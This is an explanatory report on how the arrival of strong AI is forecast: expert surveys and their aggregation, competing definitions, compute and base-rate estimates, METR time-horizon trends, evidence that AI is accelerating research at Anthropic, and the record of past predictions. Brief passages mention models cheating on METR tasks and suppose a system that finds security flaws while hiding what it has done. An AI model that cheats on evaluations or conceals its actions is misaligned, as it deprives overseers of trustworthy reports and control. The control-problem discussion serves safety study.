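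### From thousands of answers to one year

AI Impacts, the research project behind the HLMI and FAOL figures, tried to avoid this kind of selection by writing to everyone it could reach who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. It had 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 for taking part, and received 2,778 responses, or 15% (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023).

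A response rate of 15% leaves room for bias. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the invitation did not mention risk and that 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. But researchers who took their first degrees in Asia were less likely than average to reply and tended to expect HLMI earlier, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

Half the researchers in the survey gave the number of years until HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half gave its chance of existing in 10, 20 and 40 years. The two questions should produce matching forecasts, but Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, shows from the raw answers that they didn't. The first group's median answer was a 50% chance in 20 years, while the second group's was 30% in 20 years and 50% only in 40. The change in wording roughly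 doubled the time until a 50% chance, even though the target stayed the same. Perhaps the years in the question suggested to people what a sensible range would be.

AI Impacts then combined the answers into a single forecast. It fitted a smooth curve to each researcher's three answers, showing how the chance of HLMI rises year by year, and averaged the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average crosses 50%.

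The choice between mean and median matters a great deal when people disagree sharply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five researchers put the chance of full automation by some year at 1%, 2%, 5%, 90% and 95%. The mean is about 39%, which none of them believes, and the median is 5%, which doesn't reflect how confident the two highest answers are. Adamczewski found a similar split in real answers about FAOL, with one large cluster near zero and another near certainty for both 2080 and 2100.

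Averaging the years would be worse, because a few respondents gave such large numbers that the mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

Adamczewski's own summary, which combines the task and occupation questions and uses medians, gives a 20% chance of automating everything by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. So the same researchers' answers can support a date of 2047, 2073 or 2116, depending on how someone reads them. He says he has very little confidence that medians are better than means. His more useful advice is to report at least two points on the curve, along with how much people disagree. For 2048, the middle half of researchers gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

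He also found that others quote the HLMI date far more often than the FAOL date. Someone arguing that strong AI is far off could just as accurately quote the same survey's FAOL date, 2116.

Changes over time are easier to interpret, as long as the wording stays the same. Between 2022 and 2023 the HLMI date moved from 2060 to 2047 and the FAOL date from 2164 to 2116. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, and its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought," which suggests that expectations have kept moving earlier.

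However, different surveys can define the same label differently. An earlier survey, run in 2012 and 2013, used "HLMI" for machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, a much lower bar than doing every task. Another team changed the definition again in 2019, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns about comparing that team's results with its own.

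### Capability, deployment and transformation

An engineer who says AGI will arrive by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* to separate three events. First, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Later, people use it widely in products and workplaces. The third event, social transformation, begins when the system measurably affects things like productivity, employment or national security.

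The gaps between these events can be long. American factories took two to four decades to become much more productive after they began using electric power. AI may spread faster, since nobody has to rewire a building to use it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, although signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganizing a hospital around one.

HLMI and FAOL are both about capability, and the survey told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption." Sarma and colleagues at RAND mistakenly write that FAOL also requires economic deployment. The mistake is understandable, and some respondents may have made it too, which would help explain the late date.

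Metaculus also measures capability, through tests. LEAP's definition of AGI is partly about deployment, because the system has to be on sale at a capped price, though nobody has to buy it. "Transformative AI," another common target, is defined by the last stage, as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The Information reported in 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to tie their definition of AGI to systems that could earn about $100 billion in profit.

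For the control problem, capability matters most. A dangerous system could do harm before anyone sells it, and one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased. Sarma and colleagues also note that systems may become dangerous in areas such as hacking, biology and persuasion before they meet any definition of AGI.

A distant FAOL date offers limited reassurance, because full automation arrives only when machines can do every occupation. If the last one is something like surgery or childcare, machines could by then have been better than people at computer security and AI research for decades. Someone who cares mainly about unemployment has a better reason to use FAOL, or to wait for evidence of deployment.

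### A mathematician that can't run a shop

A useful test of these definitions is a system that can prove famous theorems but can't run a small business by itself or do any physical work. The first ability is no longer hypothetical, since Claude helped Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

| Target | Does the system meet it? | Deciding factor |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | No | It can't do physical tasks or manage a business |
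| FAOL | No, unless other machines can do the remaining jobs | FAOL counts all machines together |
| LEAP's AGI | No | Managing a business is mainly non-physical work |
| Metaculus's AGI | No | It can't assemble the model car |
| Transformative AI | Possibly | It depends on what people do with the theorems |

The system fails the first four for different reasons, so different improvements would change the result. If engineers gave it a good robotic arm, it might pass all of Metaculus's tests and still bankrupt the shop. 80,000 Hours considers the Metaculus definition too strict because it requires robotics, which has developed more slowly than other kinds of AI, and too loose because it does not require a system to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas. Learning to manage a business would bring the system closer to LEAP's AGI, which does not require hands, but the system would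 still not be HLMI.

Broader definitions leave room for disagreement about whether a system counts as strong AI. If the term means matching people in "most or all" cognitive work, the answer depends on whether one insists on "all." OpenAI's charter refers to most economically valuable work, so someone would have to decide how to weigh mathematics against plumbing, and whether to count work by hours, wages or number of jobs.

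An alternative to the yes-or-no question is a score. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and others that divides human cognition into ten areas, including reasoning, memory and perception, and tests AI models on each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with serious weaknesses in long-term memory. A score shows progress that a single threshold would miss, but it can mislead anyone who takes 57% to mean that a bit more than half the work is done, because the last weakness might be the one that keeps a system from running the shop.

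None of these verdicts is a good guide to safety. A system that meets none of the definitions because it can't deal with suppliers or carry boxes might still be excellent at finding security flaws and hiding what it has done.

### Who is moving the target

Skeptics are sometimes right to change the definition of strong AI after a machine meets it, though people who think strong AI is close often complain about this. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might say it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. Eighteen years later, a machine that could only play chess beat the world champion. Hofstadter had chosen chess because people who are good at it can usually do many other things. Once a machine could play that well without being able to do those other things, chess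 was no longer a sensible test of general intelligence.

Metaculus's exam questions and programming problems also looked demanding when its forecasters adopted them, before ChatGPT, but they are now much easier for AI models than running a shop. It would be reasonable to write a harder definition today, but less reasonable to claim that the old one had always required business skills.

When a critic changes the definition of strong AI, we can tell a correction from an evasion by whether the critic commits to the new target. A skeptic who says that proving theorems doesn't count should be able to name something that would, such as running a shop at a profit for a year without help. If a machine then does this and the skeptic rejects it only because a machine did it, the skeptic can fairly be accused of evasion. The AI Impacts surveys do well by this standard, because they have asked nearly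 identical questions about HLMI since 2016. Their "every task" criterion may be too strict, but AI Impacts did not make it stricter in response to the latest model.

Enthusiasts can also move the target, by lowering it until current systems qualify or by never defining it. In early 2025 the leaders of AI companies were predicting AGI within two to five years, and 80,000 Hours marks their definition as "unclear." The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review of the industry, includes the forecast "AGI 2027" with no definition to check it against. If AI models in 2028 can prove theorems and write most software but still can't run a shop, some readers will say the forecast came true and others will say it failed.

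## How the nearness of strong AI is estimated

Forecasters can calculate a date for strong AI instead of relying on experts' opinions. The simplest calculations use only the number of years in which researchers have failed to build it. Others estimate the computing power it would need, or extend a measured trend in what AI can do. In November 2026 several forecasters moved their dates much earlier after trying to account for the help AI now gives its developers.

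### Counting the years without success

Researchers have been trying to build general AI since 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field its name. Someone who knew nothing else about AI could estimate the chance of success with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After *n* failed attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). If each year from 1957 to 2026 counts as a failed attempt, *n* is 70 and the chance for 2027 is 1/72, or 1.4%. The chance of success within the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1), which comes to 10/81, or about 12%, for the ten years to 2036.

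Laplace's rule gives implausibly high estimates for the early years. In 1956 it would have put the chance of general AI at 50% within a year and 95% within twenty. The estimate also depends on when the counting starts. If the serious attempt began in 2012, when neural networks started winning image-recognition contests, there are only 14 failures to count, and the chance by 2036 rises to 40%.

Tom Davidson, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, dealt with both problems in his 2021 report *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines*. In his version the forecaster chooses the chance of success in the first year, *f*, and the chance after *n* failures becomes

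1 / (1/*f* + *n*)

Setting *f* to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson looked at how often people had settled famous mathematical conjectures or built ambitious technologies, and chose values of *f* around 1/300.

| Chance assumed for the first year | Chance in 2027 | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

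The starting date now matters much less. With a first-year chance of 1/300, counting from 2012 instead of 1956 raises the chance of general AI by 2036 only from 2.6% to 3.1%. Davidson also tried counting research effort and computing power instead of years, since a year's work is a bigger attempt in a large field than in a small one. Weighing these versions together, he put the chance at about 8%.

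None of this takes into account how well AI works. Every year without general AI lowers the estimate a little, so 2026 lowered it too, even though Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis that November. Davidson meant his figure as a starting point for forecasters to adjust in light of other evidence. It is most useful against someone who thinks the chance of strong AI in the next decade is practically zero, because even a person who ignored all recent progress would have trouble reaching an estimate much below 1%.

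### Estimating the computing power

For decades the main alternative was to compare computers with brains. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much processing a brain does and when a cheap computer would match it. The most detailed version was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. She estimated how many calculations it would take to train an AI system able to transform the economy. Her lowest figure was based on the calculations a person's brain does between birth and adulthood, and her highest on all the calculations done by nervous systems over the course of evolution. She then projected when somebody could afford that much computing, given cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets. Her median estimate was about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 two years later.

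Those comparisons range from roughly 10^24 to 10^41 calculations, but because computing grows so quickly, errors of this kind matter less than one might expect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strong AI needs 10,000 times as much computing as the largest training run so far, and that the largest run quadruples every year. Training runs would reach that size in about 6.6 years. A requirement a thousand times higher would add only five years, provided that budgets could keep quadrupling. One weakness of the method is that they can't do so for long. Another is that an engineer may need far more or far less computing than a brain uses, much as an airplane and a bird use different amounts of energy.

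In an early 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues reported that models based on computing power mostly pointed to strong AI arriving in the 2030s. They think trends in computing are informative because they follow from the economics of hardware and from large investments. But they want independent researchers to test the models' assumptions as thoroughly as scientists test climate models. Forecasters still use computing power as an input, but they no longer have to guess at strong AI's requirements from biology alone, because AI systems can now do enough useful work for people to measure their progress directly.

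### Measuring a time horizon

Forecasters use METR's time horizon more than any other measurement. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs." METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because ordinary test scores are hard to interpret. Nobody can tell from a score of 70% on a programming test what a model could do at work, but most people have some idea of what a two-hour job involves.

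METR first pays skilled people to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It gives each AI model the same tasks, usually with six attempts at each, and checks whether the model cheated. Models nearly always succeed at tasks that take people a few seconds and often fail at ones that take days. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results to show how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve crosses 80%.

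An AI model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes tasks that take people two hours in much less time, and its chance of success varies between those tasks rather than being 50% on each. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon it had first estimated at a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length and always failed on another third.

The horizons have grown very quickly, but the measurements have become much less certain. Most of the figures below are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision with more long tasks. Cotra gave the last figure in March.

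| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 7 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals widen because the best models began to pass nearly every task. A test that a model almost always passes can show that the model's ability is high but not how high. Long tasks are also expensive to time. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. By May it was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) therefore presented new METR tests, the ones that put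 the best horizon at about a working week.

### Extending the trend

A trend that doubles at a steady rate is simple to extend. The wait for a longer task is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed, or

*d* × log₂(target length ÷ present length)

In May 2026 the longest tasks that AI models completed with 80% success took people about 3 hours and 6 minutes. That length would have to double 1.4 times to reach an eight-hour working day and 5.75 times to reach a working month of 167 hours. METR found that task length doubled every 4.3 months for models since 2023, and about every seven months over the whole period since 2019.

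| Doubling time | Eight-hour task at 80% success | 167-hour task at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 months | 6 months (November 2026) | 25 months (June 2028) |
| 7 months | 10 months (March 2027) | 40 months (September 2029) |

METR's longer doubling time is 196 days, closer to six and a half months, which would shorten the 40 months to 37. With the 3.6-month doubling time from METR's latest tests, AI would be able to do month-long tasks in early 2028.

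METR fitted all these rates to 50% horizons, so applying them to an 80% horizon assumes that both grow equally fast. METR says the two trends have been very similar. The calculation also assumes that the growth rate stays constant and that a month-long task differs from a three-hour one only in length. Even if these assumptions hold, the calculation gives only the date when AI can do tasks of a chosen length. Dating strong AI also requires deciding what length would count, and people who agree about the trend can choose lengths that put the date years apart.

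The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR revised its set, the measured horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, although neither model had changed. This shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found, in the same data, that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed that easier stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the doublings in METR's trend were relatively easy. But progress did not slow down when the harder stretch began. METR's doubling time is about three months when only models since 2024 are counted.

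METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used rougher data to study other kinds of work, such as self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. METR found that time horizons there also grew exponentially, from different starting points, but it expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Models also did worse on messy tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a computer checked whether it passed.

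The gap Naam found between benchmarks and work inside AI companies also seems to be widening. He reconstructs an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1, while OpenAI's in-house figure works out to about 12 minutes. Between June and October, the in-house horizon grew much more slowly than popular extrapolations predicted. This slow trend in real work is better evidence of when AI could replace a company's researchers than the fast trend in self-contained tests, although some office tasks may be impossible for anyone and a few months is a short time to measure growth.

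The shape of the trend is also unclear. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability, using early data to predict later results. On three of the measures, including METR's, progress had sped up. The best fit was usually a pair of straight lines, with the line for reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer) two to three times steeper. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well. One was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date and is the shape von Foerster fitted to world population. Curves that fit past data almost equally well can therefore give very different dates for strong AI. On the fourth measure, where models get five attempts at an unusual programming task and no outside tools, Epoch found no acceleration.

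### What METR found inside Anthropic

A trend can change if AI systems start to do the research that drives it. Good described this possibility in 1965, but until recently nobody had much data on it. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team examined scores for unreleased models, computing budgets, staff numbers and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people.

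METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, where it is clear whether a model has succeeded, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, and is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models does not explain it. Other causes probably mattered more when the speed-up began in late 2025. AP (2026) reported more broadly that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

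The main public evidence is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, estimating how difficult each benchmark is from which models do well on it. Anthropic keeps its own version, which includes models it has not released. Scores on that version have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

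Outsiders can't check much of the rest. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its reasons for the 80% figure. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

So readers have to decide how far to trust METR's judgment. One reason to trust it is that the result went against expectations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says METR's team had not expected much acceleration and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR also took no payment for the work. But outside scientists can't repeat the analysis, and METR relied less on the part that anyone can examine.

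### From twice the progress to ten times the speed

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubled pace implies far more than each researcher doing twice as much. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the hidden evidence. Her calculation has three steps.

Cotra first separates researchers' contribution to progress from that of computing power. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find methods that get more out of the same computing power. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. Doubling the pace brings the total to four. Computing power still contributes one, so better methods must now contribute three, or three times as much as before. If methods had contributed two units out of three, they would have to rise to five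 out of six, or two and a half times as much. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes.

She then separates researchers' work from the experiments they run. People have to test their ideas, and testing uses computing power that AI assistance doesn't supply. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter equally, in a formula that economists call Cobb-Douglas:

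progress in methods = √(labor × computing power for experiments)

If computing power follows its past trend, doubling progress takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

Finally, ideas get harder to find, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, and faster research uses them up sooner. Anthropic can't hire people fast enough to make up the difference, so AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the doubled pace. Cotra guesses that after several months, the necessary speed-up is about ten times. She means that each researcher works as if ten days passed for them during every ordinary day. This would usually get more done than turning each researcher into a team of ten, since ten people working together rarely get ten times as much done.

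The result depends heavily on the starting figure. The table applies Cotra's first two steps to several estimates of the overall pace, assuming that training compute and better methods contributed equally in the past.

| Overall pace | Where the figure comes from | Pace of better methods | Labor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | Low end of METR's range | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | METR's estimate using models from all developers | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
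| 2 times | METR's main estimate | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | High end of METR's range | 5 times | 25 times |

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times becomes almost 3 to 25 times for researchers' speed, and Cotra's third step then widens it further. "About ten times" is a fair middle value, but five or twenty would fit the data nearly as well.

Anthropic's staff say informally that their internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's figure, but people may be bad at judging this. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a more objective but narrower comparison. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, and METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up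 of 1.8 times. That is the gain from replacing one AI model with another, so the gain over having no AI could be much larger. The experiment was a small pilot on one task, with a result that a computer could measure.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the group's new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, five days after METR's assessment. They take METR's figures to mean that AI alone has sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate, which puts the real world five months ahead of the scenario.

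They mainly forecast when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, which they define as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. All the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster with the shortest timelines, gave it only an even chance of happening before 2029.

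A superhuman AI researcher might still be unable to run a shop, so the group also forecasts "top-expert-dominating AI", which is closer to strong AI. Such a system would be better than top human experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work. The forecasters give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In the spring, the median LEAP expert expected a similar system around 2050.

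Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in "research taste," or skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help to researchers for each point gained on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
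| Extend employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only results that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The close agreement among these estimates is weaker confirmation than it seems, because they aren't independent. Most rely on data from Anthropic, on METR's assessment of Anthropic, or on both. If Anthropic's progress is unusual or its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, most of the dates will be wrong in the same direction.

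The group acknowledges a serious failure of its own model. In a forecast published less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. The model simulates many possible futures with different assumptions about, for example, how much computing power matters for research. To update it, the forecasters discarded every simulation that did not match METR's figure. This standard method works well when the model is basically right and only the inputs were uncertain. If the model itself is wrong, the few simulations that survive may match the present by accident, which would make them poor guides to the future.

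Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure but could not reach strong conclusions. They did find that the forecast is sensitive to details. For example, if the simulations must also match a 1.2-times speed-up in May, the predicted arrival is later than February. The February date therefore deserves less weight than the simpler extrapolations, and the whole forecast is best read as conditional on METR being right and the recent pace continuing.

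### One company and one index

Anthropic may not represent the industry. When METR included models from every developer, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR suggests either that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Todd had already offered similar explanations in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* for a jump in Anthropic's scores earlier in 2026. The company had been behind on Epoch's index and may just have caught up. It may also have increased its training compute by an unusual amount, which nobody can repeat every few months. METR's access to internal data has made the compute explanation less likely, but Anthropic may still just have been catching up.

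Mowshowitz says that someone who looks only at released models can see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that Anthropic has not released. If the acceleration were real but confined to Anthropic, the control problem would be hardly less urgent, since it has to be solved before any company builds a dangerous system. Finding the acceleration at only one company would matter more for the estimate itself, because a pattern in one company's data is more likely to be a fluke.

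The index raises a different problem, because its points may not represent equal improvements. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody can say whether AI is improving exponentially or slowing down without a scale whose steps are all the same size, like the degrees on a thermometer. No such scale exists for AI ability. Scores of 130, 140 and 150 show which model is best, but they can't show that progress has doubled, since the second ten points might represent a far bigger or smaller improvement than the first. Fithian's flat stretch between two and 30 minutes shows how a scale can look evenly spaced when it isn't.

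High scores also don't guarantee useful work, since the two models that top Epoch's index were among those that fell short in Hong's test. Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November tests. The benchmarks in the index lean toward mathematics and programming, the areas where training works best.

This is a strong objection to treating the index as a measure of general intelligence. It is weaker against the claim that AI is speeding up AI research. Much of that research is programming and running experiments with measurable results, so a model may speed it up even if it can't judge a philosophical argument.

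### Whether the acceleration can continue

Researchers can't test ideas faster than their computers allow, and AI assistance doesn't create more chips. Cotra's formula accounts for this by giving labor and experiments equal weight, but nobody knows the right weights. If labor mattered less, with progress in methods growing as the 0.3 power of labor instead of its square root, multiplying labor by ten would only double that progress instead of roughly tripling it, as in Cotra's formula. The more computing power limits research, the more AI help it must have taken to produce the pace METR measured, and the less any further help will add.

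Other parts of the job could become bottlenecks too. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to infer how much AI helps from how much code Anthropic produces. One commenter on his analysis considers researchers who used to spend half their time writing code. If AI made that part instant, they could do twice as much of everything else, and so would need twice as much code. If a company's code output rises by much more than that, either AI is helping with the rest of the work or a lot of the extra code is wasted. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Another commenter describes a team that tests more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often.

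Cotra writes in the subtitle of an essay that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on which of two effects is stronger. Better AI makes research faster, but each new discovery takes more research than the last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next doubling of AI capability takes six months. If the first effect is stronger, so that each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, ten doublings take 27 months. If the two effects cancel out, ten doublings take five years. If the second is stronger and each doubling takes 20% longer, they take 13 years. The three cases look almost the same for the first six months, and the second doubling would take only about a month less or more than if the effects cancelled out.

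A single year of faster progress therefore can't settle the matter. METR reported no bottleneck or sharp fall in returns that would stop the acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. More evidence should come fairly soon. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who assume strong AI is far off should rethink this once AI can complete software projects of several weeks by itself, or once it substantially automates more than half of AI research. On METR's latest tests, the best models have an even chance of completing tasks of about one week. Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's development tasks.

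## How past forecasts have turned out

The forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 work in a field with a poor record of predicting its own progress. For decades its best-known members overestimated how fast it would advance, but since about 2022 most forecasters have underestimated it.

### Simon, Good and Minsky

In a 1957 speech, Herbert Simon and his colleague Allen Newell made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020) points out that the chess prediction took until 1997 to come true. Simon and Newell had little evidence to base their predictions on. They admitted that successful programs of the kind they meant were "still very few," and one of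 their examples was a program that could tell the letter O from the letter A.

I. J. Good gave several dates for his ultraintelligent machine. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, and in 1962 he named 1978. By 1970 he expected the machine around 1994, give or take ten years, so his expected wait had grown from about 20 years in 1959 to about 24.

Muehlhauser (2016) traced these predictions to their original sources and concluded that people often exaggerate the early hype. Simon's line about machines doing any work a man can do is usually dated 1965 but goes back to 1960. In the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in rough physical work and in jobs that involve dealing with people face to face. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine as clever as an ordinary person within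 three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal to the article, which also got Alan Turing's first name wrong. The website The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) still lists the quotation among Minsky's failed predictions.

Ordinary researchers were more cautious than the founders. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers to match adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. The last group was right. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* shows a similar gap in later data, where the dates in public statements are about a decade earlier than those in surveys of similar people. Someone with an exciting view has more reason to publish it, so famous predictions are a poor guide to what a whole field believed.

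### Always twenty years away

According to an old joke, strong AI is always 20 years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested this on 95 predictions made since 1950. They reported that 21 of 62 experts and 13 of 33 non-experts had put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, and concluded that expertise added nothing. People get better at predicting when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI gets that feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also rejected the suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, because only 12 of 55 predictors chose a date within five years of their own expected death.

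The comparison between experts and non-experts was based on a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace, who runs the AI Impacts surveys, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person reached their prediction (AI Impacts, *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*). As a result, I. J. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil were in both groups. Sotala accepted the correction in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) and noted that Grace could find the error because the data were public.

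Armstrong then sorted the predictors properly and found that 54% of researchers who worked specifically on general AI had predicted it would arrive in 10 to 25 years, compared with 47% of futurists and 27% of other AI researchers. So the joke describes people who had made general AI their career better than it describes the field as a whole.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that the 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest, and they suspected that recent ones would fail in the same way. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* argues that failed predictions are not a fair sample, because they over-represent short-range forecasts. If one person in 1990 predicted strong AI by 2005 and another by 2040, only the first could have been proved wrong by 2012.

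Checking whether the predicted wait gets shorter is a better test of the joke. In the surveys by AI Impacts, the median wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 45 years in 2016 to 24 years in 2023. Since it fell by 21 years in a seven-year period, researchers were not just repeating a comfortable number, though they may still have been wrong.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. He has a stake in the answer, because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But he counts his own forecasts among those that predicted too little progress. The table combines his figures with results from LEAP, an expert panel he belongs to.

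| Subject | Who made the forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems | Todd, from August 2025 | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard programming problems | LEAP experts, November–December 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey |
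| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open math problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | 2026 |

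The time-horizon forecasts suggest that the error came from expecting progress to continue at its long-run rate rather than the faster recent one. When the Forecasting Research Institute began this round of questions on April 20, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted about 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which matches the long-run rate of doubling every seven months. Todd predicted nearly six hours, which matches the recent rate of doubling every 4.3 months. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes while people were still answering the survey.

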